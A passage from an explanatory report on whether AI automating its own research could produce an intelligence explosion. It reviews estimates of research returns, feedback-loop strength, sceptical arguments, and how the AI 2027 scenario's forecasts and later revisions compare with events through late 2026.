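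When agents worked alone, in the NanoGPT speedrun and on the unpublished papers, they usually ran out of good ideas before they ran out of budget. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from the speedrun that the returns to additional spending currently diminish much faster for agents than for people. More chips would have done little for these agents. The shortage of chips may become decisive only after agents get better at judging which experiments are worth running and can propose enough of them to use all the available chips.

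### Experiments that could settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues propose that a laboratory randomly assign different amounts of labour and computing power for experiments to its research teams and compare their progress. Varying agent labour would be cheaper than varying the number of people. It would be cheaper still for a company to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

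Doubling research labour is too small a change to tell the competing views apart. All the elasticities in the table above predict a pace between 1.3 and 1.5 times today's, and ordinary differences between teams would hide a gap that small. With 30 times the labour, the predictions range from 1.9 to 11.7 times today's pace. A laboratory can't hire that many researchers for a trial, but it could run that many agents if they were good enough to count as researchers.

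The trial would also have to include large models, because discoveries made on small ones may not work at full scale. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales. Only a company with enough chips for a leading model could run the most informative version of the trial, and it would have to take those chips from its next release.

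## Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much improvements in AI were helping to produce further improvements. They put this feedback at a little over half the strength needed to keep progress accelerating by itself. Their inputs are rough, though, and replacing one with another published estimate reverses the result. The fifth premise, that each gain in AI ability yields enough further gains to outweigh diminishing returns, is still unsettled.

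### Why full automation may not be enough

Good argued for an intelligence explosion without settling how hard each new design would be. The explosion may not happen if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady pace.

Automated researchers would face the same problem, but their advances would also let a company run more of them on the same chips. Progress would then speed up only if the research workforce grew faster than the difficulty of the next advance.

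Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with an example in their 2025 report for Forethought. One automated researcher writes one paper a month. After a certain number of papers, the company can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. The table compares two assumptions about how many papers each doubling takes.

| Doubling | Researchers at work | Papers needed (fizzle) | Months | Papers needed (explosion) | Months |
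|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both cases. In the fizzle, each doubling of the workforce takes three times as many papers as the one before, so progress slows. In the explosion, each doubling takes only one and a half times as many, and a workforce twice as large finishes them sooner, so progress speeds up. If that pattern never changed, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Physical limits would stop the process before then, but nobody knows how much progress would come first.

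### Eth and Davidson's measure of research returns

Eth and Davidson summarise this race in one number, r, which is how many times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. A doubling in quality means that the same chips can do twice as much intellectual work. Once AI does all the research, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential at exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1. In the example above, r is about 0.63 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

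Progress could still be fast even if the feedback loop fizzles. If the first doubling after full automation takes one month and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which makes AI software about 30 times better in less than a year. If r were 3 instead, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything, by comparing past improvements in software with growth in the number of people working on it. Forethought collected Epoch AI's estimates of r.

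| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Programs that check whether logical conditions are compatible | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming (a common method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson gave most weight to image recognition because it was the closest of the five to leading AI systems. The 90 percent range for the image recognition estimate runs from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes values at which the feedback loop would fizzle out. They also cited preliminary work by Epoch AI that suggested a value at least as high for language models.

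### Objections to the estimates of r

The estimates depend on counting researchers, and it is hard to decide whom to count. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used the number of people who had published papers in a field. A count limited to language research leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also improved language models. If their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate of r will be too high or too low.

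Most estimates also measure how much less compute it takes to train a model to the same level of capability, whereas the argument about a growing workforce depends on how much compute a model needs to run. More efficient training does let a company build a more capable model with the same chips, but nobody knows how many additional researchers a given gain in capability is worth.

The historical data also come from years in which companies kept buying more chips. If progress in algorithms depended on that growth, r would be lower with a fixed number of chips.

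Other omissions make r look lower than it is. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better training in reasoning or better tools. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary researchers, although a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

### A possible tenfold speed-up

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) raise these objections in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, but still conclude that an explosion is possible. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

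Chan and colleagues first estimated how many automated researchers a company could run. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, agents used about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a person up to a day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and they consider anything from 2 million to 200 million plausible. This assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

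They then calculated how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Their formula has the same form as Whitfill and Wu's but leaves out computing power:

rate of improvement = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is again the quality of AI software, E is research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

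Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages across the three areas were 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. At those values, each doubling in software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, which is roughly the current pace, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

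This result is sensitive to small changes in the exponents. If the gap between λ and β were half as large, the same calculation would give 32 months instead of 17, and if there were no gap, progress wouldn't accelerate at all. The 90 percent ranges for two of the three areas extend well below r = 1.

The value of λ is also suspiciously high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by 2.6, but large groups of researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work, which implies a λ below 1. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

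The calculation also leaves out limits on computing power and data, tasks that AI can't do, and processes that simply take time. Chan and colleagues found mixed evidence on computing power and very little direct evidence on the rest. They note that the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, although models can generate their own training data in subjects like mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every new generation took that long to train, a company could complete at most four a year, however fast its researchers were. It could also keep improving an existing model without retraining it from the start, but nobody knows how much improvement that would allow.

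There is little independent evidence, even though the paper by Chan and colleagues has many prominent authors. Eth and Davidson are among the 22, so the paper isn't an outside check on their 2025 report. Its estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill, and Whitfill also worked on the calibration by Cunningham's group. Chan and colleagues concluded that the gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close. They themselves call the evidence preliminary and ask governments to make AI companies report the data needed to improve it.

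### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead examined whether the feedback was already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration while AI did only part of the research. They define this as AI progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed.

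In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI from the same training compute. More capable AI then adds to the company's research effort, which produces still better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

return to research × research response × capability response > 1

- The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1 percent.
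- The research response is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- The capability response is the number of index points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient (the mathematical constant e).

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assumed that efficiency and effort both triple each year. When efficiency triples, reaching a given level of ability takes a third as much training compute as a year earlier. The figure for research effort reflects staff numbers, which have grown two- to threefold a year at leading companies, and chips, which have grown slightly more than threefold.

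They set the capability response at 6.5, based on how index scores rise with training compute, so ten times the compute adds about 15 points. They assumed that an algorithm ten times as efficient helps just as much.

With these two values, the research response must be above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per index point, for the loop to sustain itself. At that threshold, one more index point would raise research effort by about 15 percent, which would improve algorithms by about 15 percent and add about one more point. With a smaller research response, each point gained would lead to less than one further point, and the acceleration would fade.

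### Where the 9 percent comes from

Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on the research response, so they made a rough estimate. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code, when studies didn't conclusively show that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index, and Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold uplift from Claude Mythos Preview. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, and by the same percentage at each point, it rose by about 9 percent per point.

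The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. By this estimate, the acceleration wasn't self-sustaining.

The estimate probably overstates the loop's strength for several reasons. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely too high. If the true uplift were twofold, the loop's strength would be only 0.3.

Uplift also applies only to people's work, which is one part of research effort. One study found that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold uplift multiplies total effort by only 1.6. That comes to about 3 percent per index point and a loop strength of 0.2.

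But an average since early 2025 may also hide a recent increase. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first 10 of the 16 points brought an uplift of 1.5 and the last 6 raised it to 4. Each of those 6 points would then have added about 18 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that the research response is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

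The estimate also combines the uplift reported for one model with another model's index score. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

### How fast algorithms improve

The return to research depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Some cover only a model's initial training, while others also include everything done afterwards, such as training it to reason. The table shows how the result changes with each estimate. In every row, research effort triples each year, the capability response is 6.5, and the research response is about 9 percent.

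| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Growth per year | Research response needed per point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 42% | 0.2 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 18% | 0.5 |
| Initial training (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 3 times | 15% | 0.6 |
| All stages of training | 3.5 times | 13% | 0.6 |
| Software progress (used by Chan and colleagues) | 6.3 times | 9% | 0.9 |
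| All stages of training, Ho's 2026 estimate | 10 times | 7% | 1.2 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published formula. Cunningham and colleagues list the tenfold estimate but don't test how it would affect their conclusion. Using it lowers the threshold from 15 to about 7 percent, so a research response of 9 percent would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

The index's actual rise is a reason to doubt the last row. In their model, the index rises with the combined growth of algorithms and training compute. If training compute still grows four- to fivefold a year, a tenfold improvement in algorithms should add about 25 points to the index every year, but the index rose by about 15. A threefold improvement would add about 17, which fits much better.

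The tenfold estimate would fit if training compute had hardly grown since 2024. That is possible, since GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Companies no longer publish enough about their training runs to settle this, which is why Cunningham and colleagues put training compute after 2024 high on their list of data they want companies to release.

Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. Cunningham and colleagues left out the recent 100-fold growth in coding inference at OpenAI. Including it would lower the estimated return to research and make the feedback loop appear weaker.

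### Faster progress without an explosion

AI can add substantially to progress even when the loop strength is below 1. Suppose a company hires more researchers, who improve its algorithms by 1 percent. With a loop strength of 0.6, the better AI then adds another 0.6 percent, which leads to a further 0.36 percent, and so on. The total improvement is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 percent.

As long as companies keep adding staff and chips, AI could therefore more than double the long-run rate of improvement in algorithms without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is compatible with both a loop strength of 0.6 and the early part of an explosion.

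### Temporary growth spurts

Even if the feedback loop became strong enough to sustain itself, it might later weaken. AI will probably help with some parts of model development much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this unevenness could make growth speed up for a while and then slow down.

Amdahl's law applies here too. If two processes each use half of the computing power for training and AI can improve only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient. Progress would then stall unless AI also started to improve the other process.

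Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve a lot.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an early example of a closed loop with a small effect. It is a coding agent that uses Gemini models to write programs, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. In 2025 it found a way to cut Gemini's own training time by about 1 percent. With a capability response of 6.5, a 1 percent efficiency gain adds less than a tenth of an index point. To sustain an acceleration, an agent would need to keep finding many such improvements, or much larger ones.

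AI can also speed up research by reducing the compute needed to run models, because a company can then run more agents on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this extra loop could produce a self-sustaining acceleration even if the main loop was too weak to do so alone. They think the main loop is weak at present, because agents in the NanoGPT speedrun ran out of useful ideas quickly.

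### Better at AI research, or better at everything

The feedback loop requires only that AI get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. Algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate while AI improved much more slowly at running a business or treating patients. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, with the largest gains in coding, mathematics and other work that a computer can check.

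In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce AI that surpasses people at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. AI that improved itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at its tests, but might not improve at the work those tests are supposed to represent.

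Reed starts by observing that AI models tend to become good at whatever they can practise. Programmers have made a vast amount of code public, and code is the work itself, whereas for most other jobs the internet contains only descriptions and advice. He compares learning from this material to learning chess from commentary without ever seeing a game. He points out that nobody has published a database of successful business negotiations from which a model could learn.

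Automated researchers might invent algorithms that learn from far less data, as people do, but Reed replies that even a very efficient learner can't learn from data that don't exist. AI might also practise in simulations, but Reed doubts that it could accurately simulate a task it didn't yet understand, or judge whether its performance in the simulation would carry over to the real task. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as whether customers will want a new product.

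Reed also considers a stronger objection, that automated researchers might not need to master every job in advance if they could build an AI that learns quickly on the job. He thinks they would still need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method worked best.

That reply is less convincing than the rest of his case. People learn jobs they have never done before, so a general ability to learn quickly must be possible. Researchers could also test a learning method on unfamiliar games, software and scientific problems without access to the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover such a method while searching for ways to raise its test scores, and that narrow progress could then quickly become broad.

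Millions of people already use AI companies' products, and these customers' work provides some of the practice that Reed considers necessary. His argument is therefore a better reason to expect a slower and more uneven takeoff than to rule one out. Reed himself expects AI to transform the world gradually, as one industry after another adopts it.

Chan and colleagues note that AI could far surpass people at hacking and mathematics long before it did so in general, which might give society more time to respond. But an AI that excelled only at tasks a computer can check could still do serious harm by hacking.

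### Feedback through chips and the economy

The calculations so far hold computing power fixed, but AI could also speed up the design and production of chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes one scenario in which AI improves both software and chip technology, and another in which it also speeds up the building of chip factories. Either could lead to an intelligence explosion even if better software alone couldn't sustain an acceleration.

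More capable AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips and more research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combined this economic loop with the technological ones. In their simple simulation based on recent trends, growth became infinite within six years if AI fully automated software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. No real economy can grow infinitely, so the result means only that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. They also found that tasks AI can't yet do wouldn't prevent this acceleration if automation advanced quickly enough.

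That simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so it offers no evidence about whether or when research will reach that point. The economic loop is slower than the software loop because companies have to build power plants, factories and data centres. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

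AI companies' revenue has recently grown about threefold a year, but investors still pay for much of their spending. The economic loop can therefore continue for a while if investors expect enough future revenue. If capability gains fail to bring in that revenue, companies may be unable to keep buying chips at the current rate.

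## How AI 2027's forecasts compare with the record

By late 2026 coding agents had developed much as AI 2027 described, but more slowly. Its authors put the overall pace at about three-quarters of the scenario's. The scenario's claims about how much AI speeds up research are harder to check, because nobody has measured this "progress multiplier" directly. In 2025 the authors moved their forecasts later, mainly because they rebuilt their model. In 2026 they moved them earlier, mainly because agents improved faster than they had expected.

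### The scenario's dated predictions

The table lists predictions about coding agents and research speed from *AI 2027* and its supporting material.

| Date | Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Coding agents make substantial changes on their own, sometimes saving hours or days, but are unreliable | Met |
| Mid-2025 | The best model scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | Missed (74.5%) |
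| Late 2025 | The leading company has a model that is great at helping with AI research | Partly met, mostly for coding |
| Early 2026 | AI solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but needs careful management | Met |
| Early 2026 | Progress multiplier of 1.5 | Not measurable, probably missed |
| End of 2026 | Progress multiplier of 1.9 | Not measurable, possibly met at Anthropic |
| End of 2026 | 80% time horizon of about three working weeks | Probably missed |
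| January 2027 | Every researcher manages a team of agents | Largely met early at OpenAI |
| January 2027 | Multiplier of 2 with the older model and 3 with the newest | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder, with a multiplier of 4 | Not yet due |

The evidence on the multiplier of 1.5 is indirect. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, cites a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding uplift of 2. The group inferred that AI was speeding up software research as a whole by much less, because experiments still needed chips. It later said that its original estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR hadn't yet published its trial in which AI slowed developers down. By the group's revised estimates, AI helped research at the end of 2025 about as much as the group had originally thought it did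 at the start of the scenario.

The figure of 1.9 has better support. If software provides half of AI progress, METR's October assessment implies that AI was making Anthropic's software research about 2.4 times as fast, or 1.8 times at the low end. The public capabilities index implied a multiplier of only about 1.1. METR's assessment is the closer comparison because the scenario describes research inside the leading company. However, the assessment covers only well-specified tasks.

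The three-week time horizon comes from a typical run of the forecasters' model. METR can't yet reliably measure horizons that long, but in late 2026 the best AI models could reportedly only complete tasks of about one working week. Their 80 percent horizons would be even shorter.

### A multiplier of 1.5 without a doubled pace

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI had not caused a sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. That is consistent with a multiplier of 1.5, because the multiplier covers only software, which accounts for about half of AI progress. The table converts the scenario's multipliers into the overall pace of progress, assuming that the other half continues at its old pace.

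| Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Total pace |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| End of 2026 | 1.9 | 1.45 |
| January 2027, newest model | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | 4 | 2.5 |

The scenario's fictional company would itself have failed Anthropic's test until January 2027.

Anthropic's test is also harder to pass because it compares the current pace with a period when staff already had some AI help. If that help had made software research 1.2 times as fast, a multiplier of 1.5 would make the total pace only 1.14 times the earlier one.

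### The most likely year and the median

AI 2027 gave 2027 as the most likely single year (the mode) for these events, but never forecast with confidence that they would happen then. Its medians, the dates by which it gave the events a 50 percent chance of happening, were later.

The most likely year for a milestone can differ from the median forecast by years. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 18 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 12 percent in 2029, with smaller chances in every later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't reach 50 percent until the end of 2029.

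Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time they published it. Their co-author Scott Alexander suggested in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that readers treat the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives both men's median forecasts for when AI will at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

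| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when drafting began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when the scenario came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Several newspapers, including The Guardian and The Independent, compared the old modal year with a new median, which exaggerated the change. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years since publication, and Lifland's by three and a half.

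### How the authors graded their predictions

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project scored AI 2027's numerical predictions for 2025. It found that, overall, the quantities had changed about 65 percent as fast as predicted.

| Item | Result for 2025 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.5%, against a forecast of 85% | Coding ability |
| 80% time horizon | 104% of the pace of a central run of the model | Coding ability |
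| Uplift to AI software research | Well behind | Research speed |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | About $20 billion, against $18 billion | Commercial success |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in October instead of June | Commercial success |
| Computing power | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run | Resources |

Only the uplift item directly concerns research speed, so the 65 percent figure is little evidence of whether AI was accelerating AI research. The figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged within categories first, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

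The time-horizon score depends on which curve counts as the prediction. The scenario's website originally displayed a faster curve that contained an error, and measured against that curve, progress was only 66 percent of the predicted pace.

Uplift scored 17 percent. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of how much AI helped at the start, and much less because uplift had grown slowly. To see how large this effect can be, suppose forecasters think that uplift is 1.2 and will reach 1.4 by the end of the year. They later decide that it rose from 1.05 to 1.23. Measured from their original estimate of 1.2, uplift grew by 0.03 instead of the predicted 0.2, a score of 15 percent. Measured from the corrected starting point of 1.05, it grew by 0.18, a score of 90 percent.

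The forecasters graded AI 2027's descriptions separately and found most of them accurate. Coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than the forecasters expected. But in the story, one company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the forecasters estimate the real lead at zero to two months.

In August 2026 the group raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 percent, and used 75 percent for its calculations. The estimate rose partly because the group dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had been among the clearest misses, and began to grade publicly available and internal AI separately. Uplift still scored far below the other items.

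The group calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of the scenario's pace. It defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Counting from April 2025, the same slower pace would move that date to around November 2027. The superhuman coder is a somewhat more demanding milestone, which may explain the later date.

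### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the separate models behind AI 2027 with a single model of both the automation of coding and the takeoff that might follow. With Lifland's estimates as inputs, the older model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 if the growth of time horizons accelerated, or in September 2028 if it stayed steady. The new model's forecast was December 2031, between three and five years later.

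| Cause | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI help before full coding automation | 2 years |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input to research | 1 year |

The largest cause combines two corrections. The old model implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the effectiveness of software research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. That left out how new ideas get harder to find.

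The old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research while still well short of a superhuman coder. It assumed that AI halfway to that milestone would have half of the eventual proportional effect. For example, if AI made research 1.1 times as fast today and a superhuman coder would make it 5 times as fast, the speedup at the halfway point would be about 2.3, the square root of 1.1 × 5. The forecasters attributed half of the overestimate to a programming bug and half to an overly optimistic method.

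The new model also predicts a slower takeoff. In its median case, improvements in research taste alone don't sustain an acceleration after AI takes over all the research, because each doubling of the multiplier takes 20 percent longer than the last. In the old model, each doubling took about 30 percent less time than the last. The difference comes mainly from a lower estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves, based on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other skills. The doublings still got faster in 38 percent of the new model's simulations.

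Lifland adjusted these results to account for faster chip production and other effects outside the model. He gave a 30 percent chance of going from full coding automation to superintelligence within a year and a 60 percent chance within three years.

### Why the dates moved earlier in 2026

Three months later, the forecasters reversed part of the change. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their median dates for AI at the level of top experts earlier by a similar amount.

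Kokotajlo and Lifland cited METR's revised time horizons and new results for models such as Claude Opus 4.6. Both had assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now assumed 4 months and Lifland 4.5. They also noted that Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release, and that some researchers they respected at AI companies still expected automated research soon.

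Kokotajlo also used his own judgement to lower the 80 percent time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That is about 1.6 fewer doublings, so if the time horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

Other forecasters also shortened their timelines. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent, mainly because agents could now complete very large software tasks when the results were easy and inexpensive to check.

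### Extrapolating coding uplift

By August the forecasters no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone, because nobody knew what horizon would correspond to full coding automation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two methods, one based on coding uplift and one on AI companies' revenue.

The uplift method follows the quantity uplift − 1, since an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. If this quantity doubles every D months, then

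months until the automated coder = D × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift − 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The table shows the formula's results for his estimates, and then with one estimate changed at a time.

| Estimates | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | 21 | May 2028 |
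| Uplift now is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The figure of 1.04 is based on METR's second trial, and he regarded it as roughly a lower bound. The 4 comes from Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Mythos Preview, and the 32 is the full model's estimate of the uplift when the automated coder arrives.

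The doubling time for uplift − 1 has the weakest support. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4 with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. Uplift − 1 therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

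The two surveys aren't closely comparable, because the first figure is a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean for a different group. Subtracting 1 also makes the calculation very sensitive to the first figure. If the true uplift in September 2025 was 1.5, the doubling time would be 2.7 months instead of 2. Kokotajlo points out that staff who always exaggerate to the same degree wouldn't distort the growth rate much, but nobody knows whether the exaggeration stayed constant.

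Uplift may not be able to keep growing to a factor of 20. By Amdahl's law, an engineer who still spends a tenth of the original time on planning and review can become at most ten times faster. AI 2027 predicts that AI will take over that work as well.

The revenue method assumes that the leading company's revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters then guess how much revenue a company would have when it develops an automated coder. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The methods use different data, but the same few people chose the inputs. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift calculation before he settled on his own estimates.

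Overall, the August forecasts were only slightly earlier than April's. Brendan Halstead, who forecast alongside the other two, gave a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. The group also started accounting for the time needed to train new models, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely. But preliminary results from P-Zero Research pointed toward faster takeoffs. Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers, and Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves.

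The AI Futures Project also clarified that its dates assume companies go as fast as technically feasible, so training pauses like those of 2026 don't count against the forecasts. This makes the forecasts harder to prove wrong. The group's list of posts showed no newer forecast as of 24 November, so its published dates don't yet reflect METR's October assessment of Anthropic.

### Which revisions came from coding agents

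| Revision | Direction | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, July 2025 | 2 years later | Corrections to the model and METR's trial in which AI slowed developers |
| New model, December 2025 | 3 to 5 years later | Mostly changes in modelling |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster growth in time horizons, Claude Opus 4.6 and growing use of coding agents |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods, and evidence on uplift and revenue |

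In December 2025, AI 2027's forecasters delayed their forecast by five years. They attributed about 0.6 years of the delay to time horizons growing more slowly than they had expected, and said that improvements in modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had. The coding agents of 2025 therefore did much less to undermine the original forecast than the size of the revision suggests. The errors in the original forecast still mattered, because its dates depended on AI greatly accelerating research before it could do all the coding.

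The April 2026 revision is the clearest response to coding agents. It concerns when agents will take over coding, the first premise of the rapid-takeoff argument. None of the revisions was based on a measured speedup in AI research. Kokotajlo had written in December that he expected little evidence on takeoff speeds in the coming year, and that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more.

### What FutureSearch and the sceptics concluded

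FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original timelines, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected. FutureSearch's *AI 2027* cites as reasons the weeks or months that experiments take and companies' commercial incentives. A company that earns more by serving customers may not devote most of its resources to automating its own research.

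FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) checked whether the leading companies were investing in speeding up their own research. It found that only Anthropic, which used Claude Code extensively, focused heavily on this. OpenAI had moved strongly towards consumer products such as its Sora video app, Google DeepMind had changed little, and xAI and Meta were concentrating on other products. FutureSearch considered this "light" evidence for a slower takeoff, and added that Anthropic was the company most likely to slow down for safety reasons.

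The assessment of OpenAI soon became outdated. By October 2026, OpenAI's researchers were delegating work to agents on a large scale, and the company had announced its automated research intern. Its consumer products evidently didn't stop it from investing in research automation. FutureSearch's point about slow experiments has held up better, since nobody has yet shown how far agents can get around a shortage of chips.

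FutureSearch thought the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a better argument for experts. When asked in October 2025 what would hold agents back for a decade, Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work." Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch said his own view was closer to the short timelines common in San Francisco than to Karpathy's.

Some sceptics made predictions that can be checked in the coming year. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) forecasts that AI will still not be improving itself in any meaningful way at the end of 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecasts that AI will make research engineering at leading companies about twice as fast by early 2027. That is a much smaller speedup than in the AI 2027 scenario, where all software research, including the parts engineers don't do, goes two to three times as fast by January.

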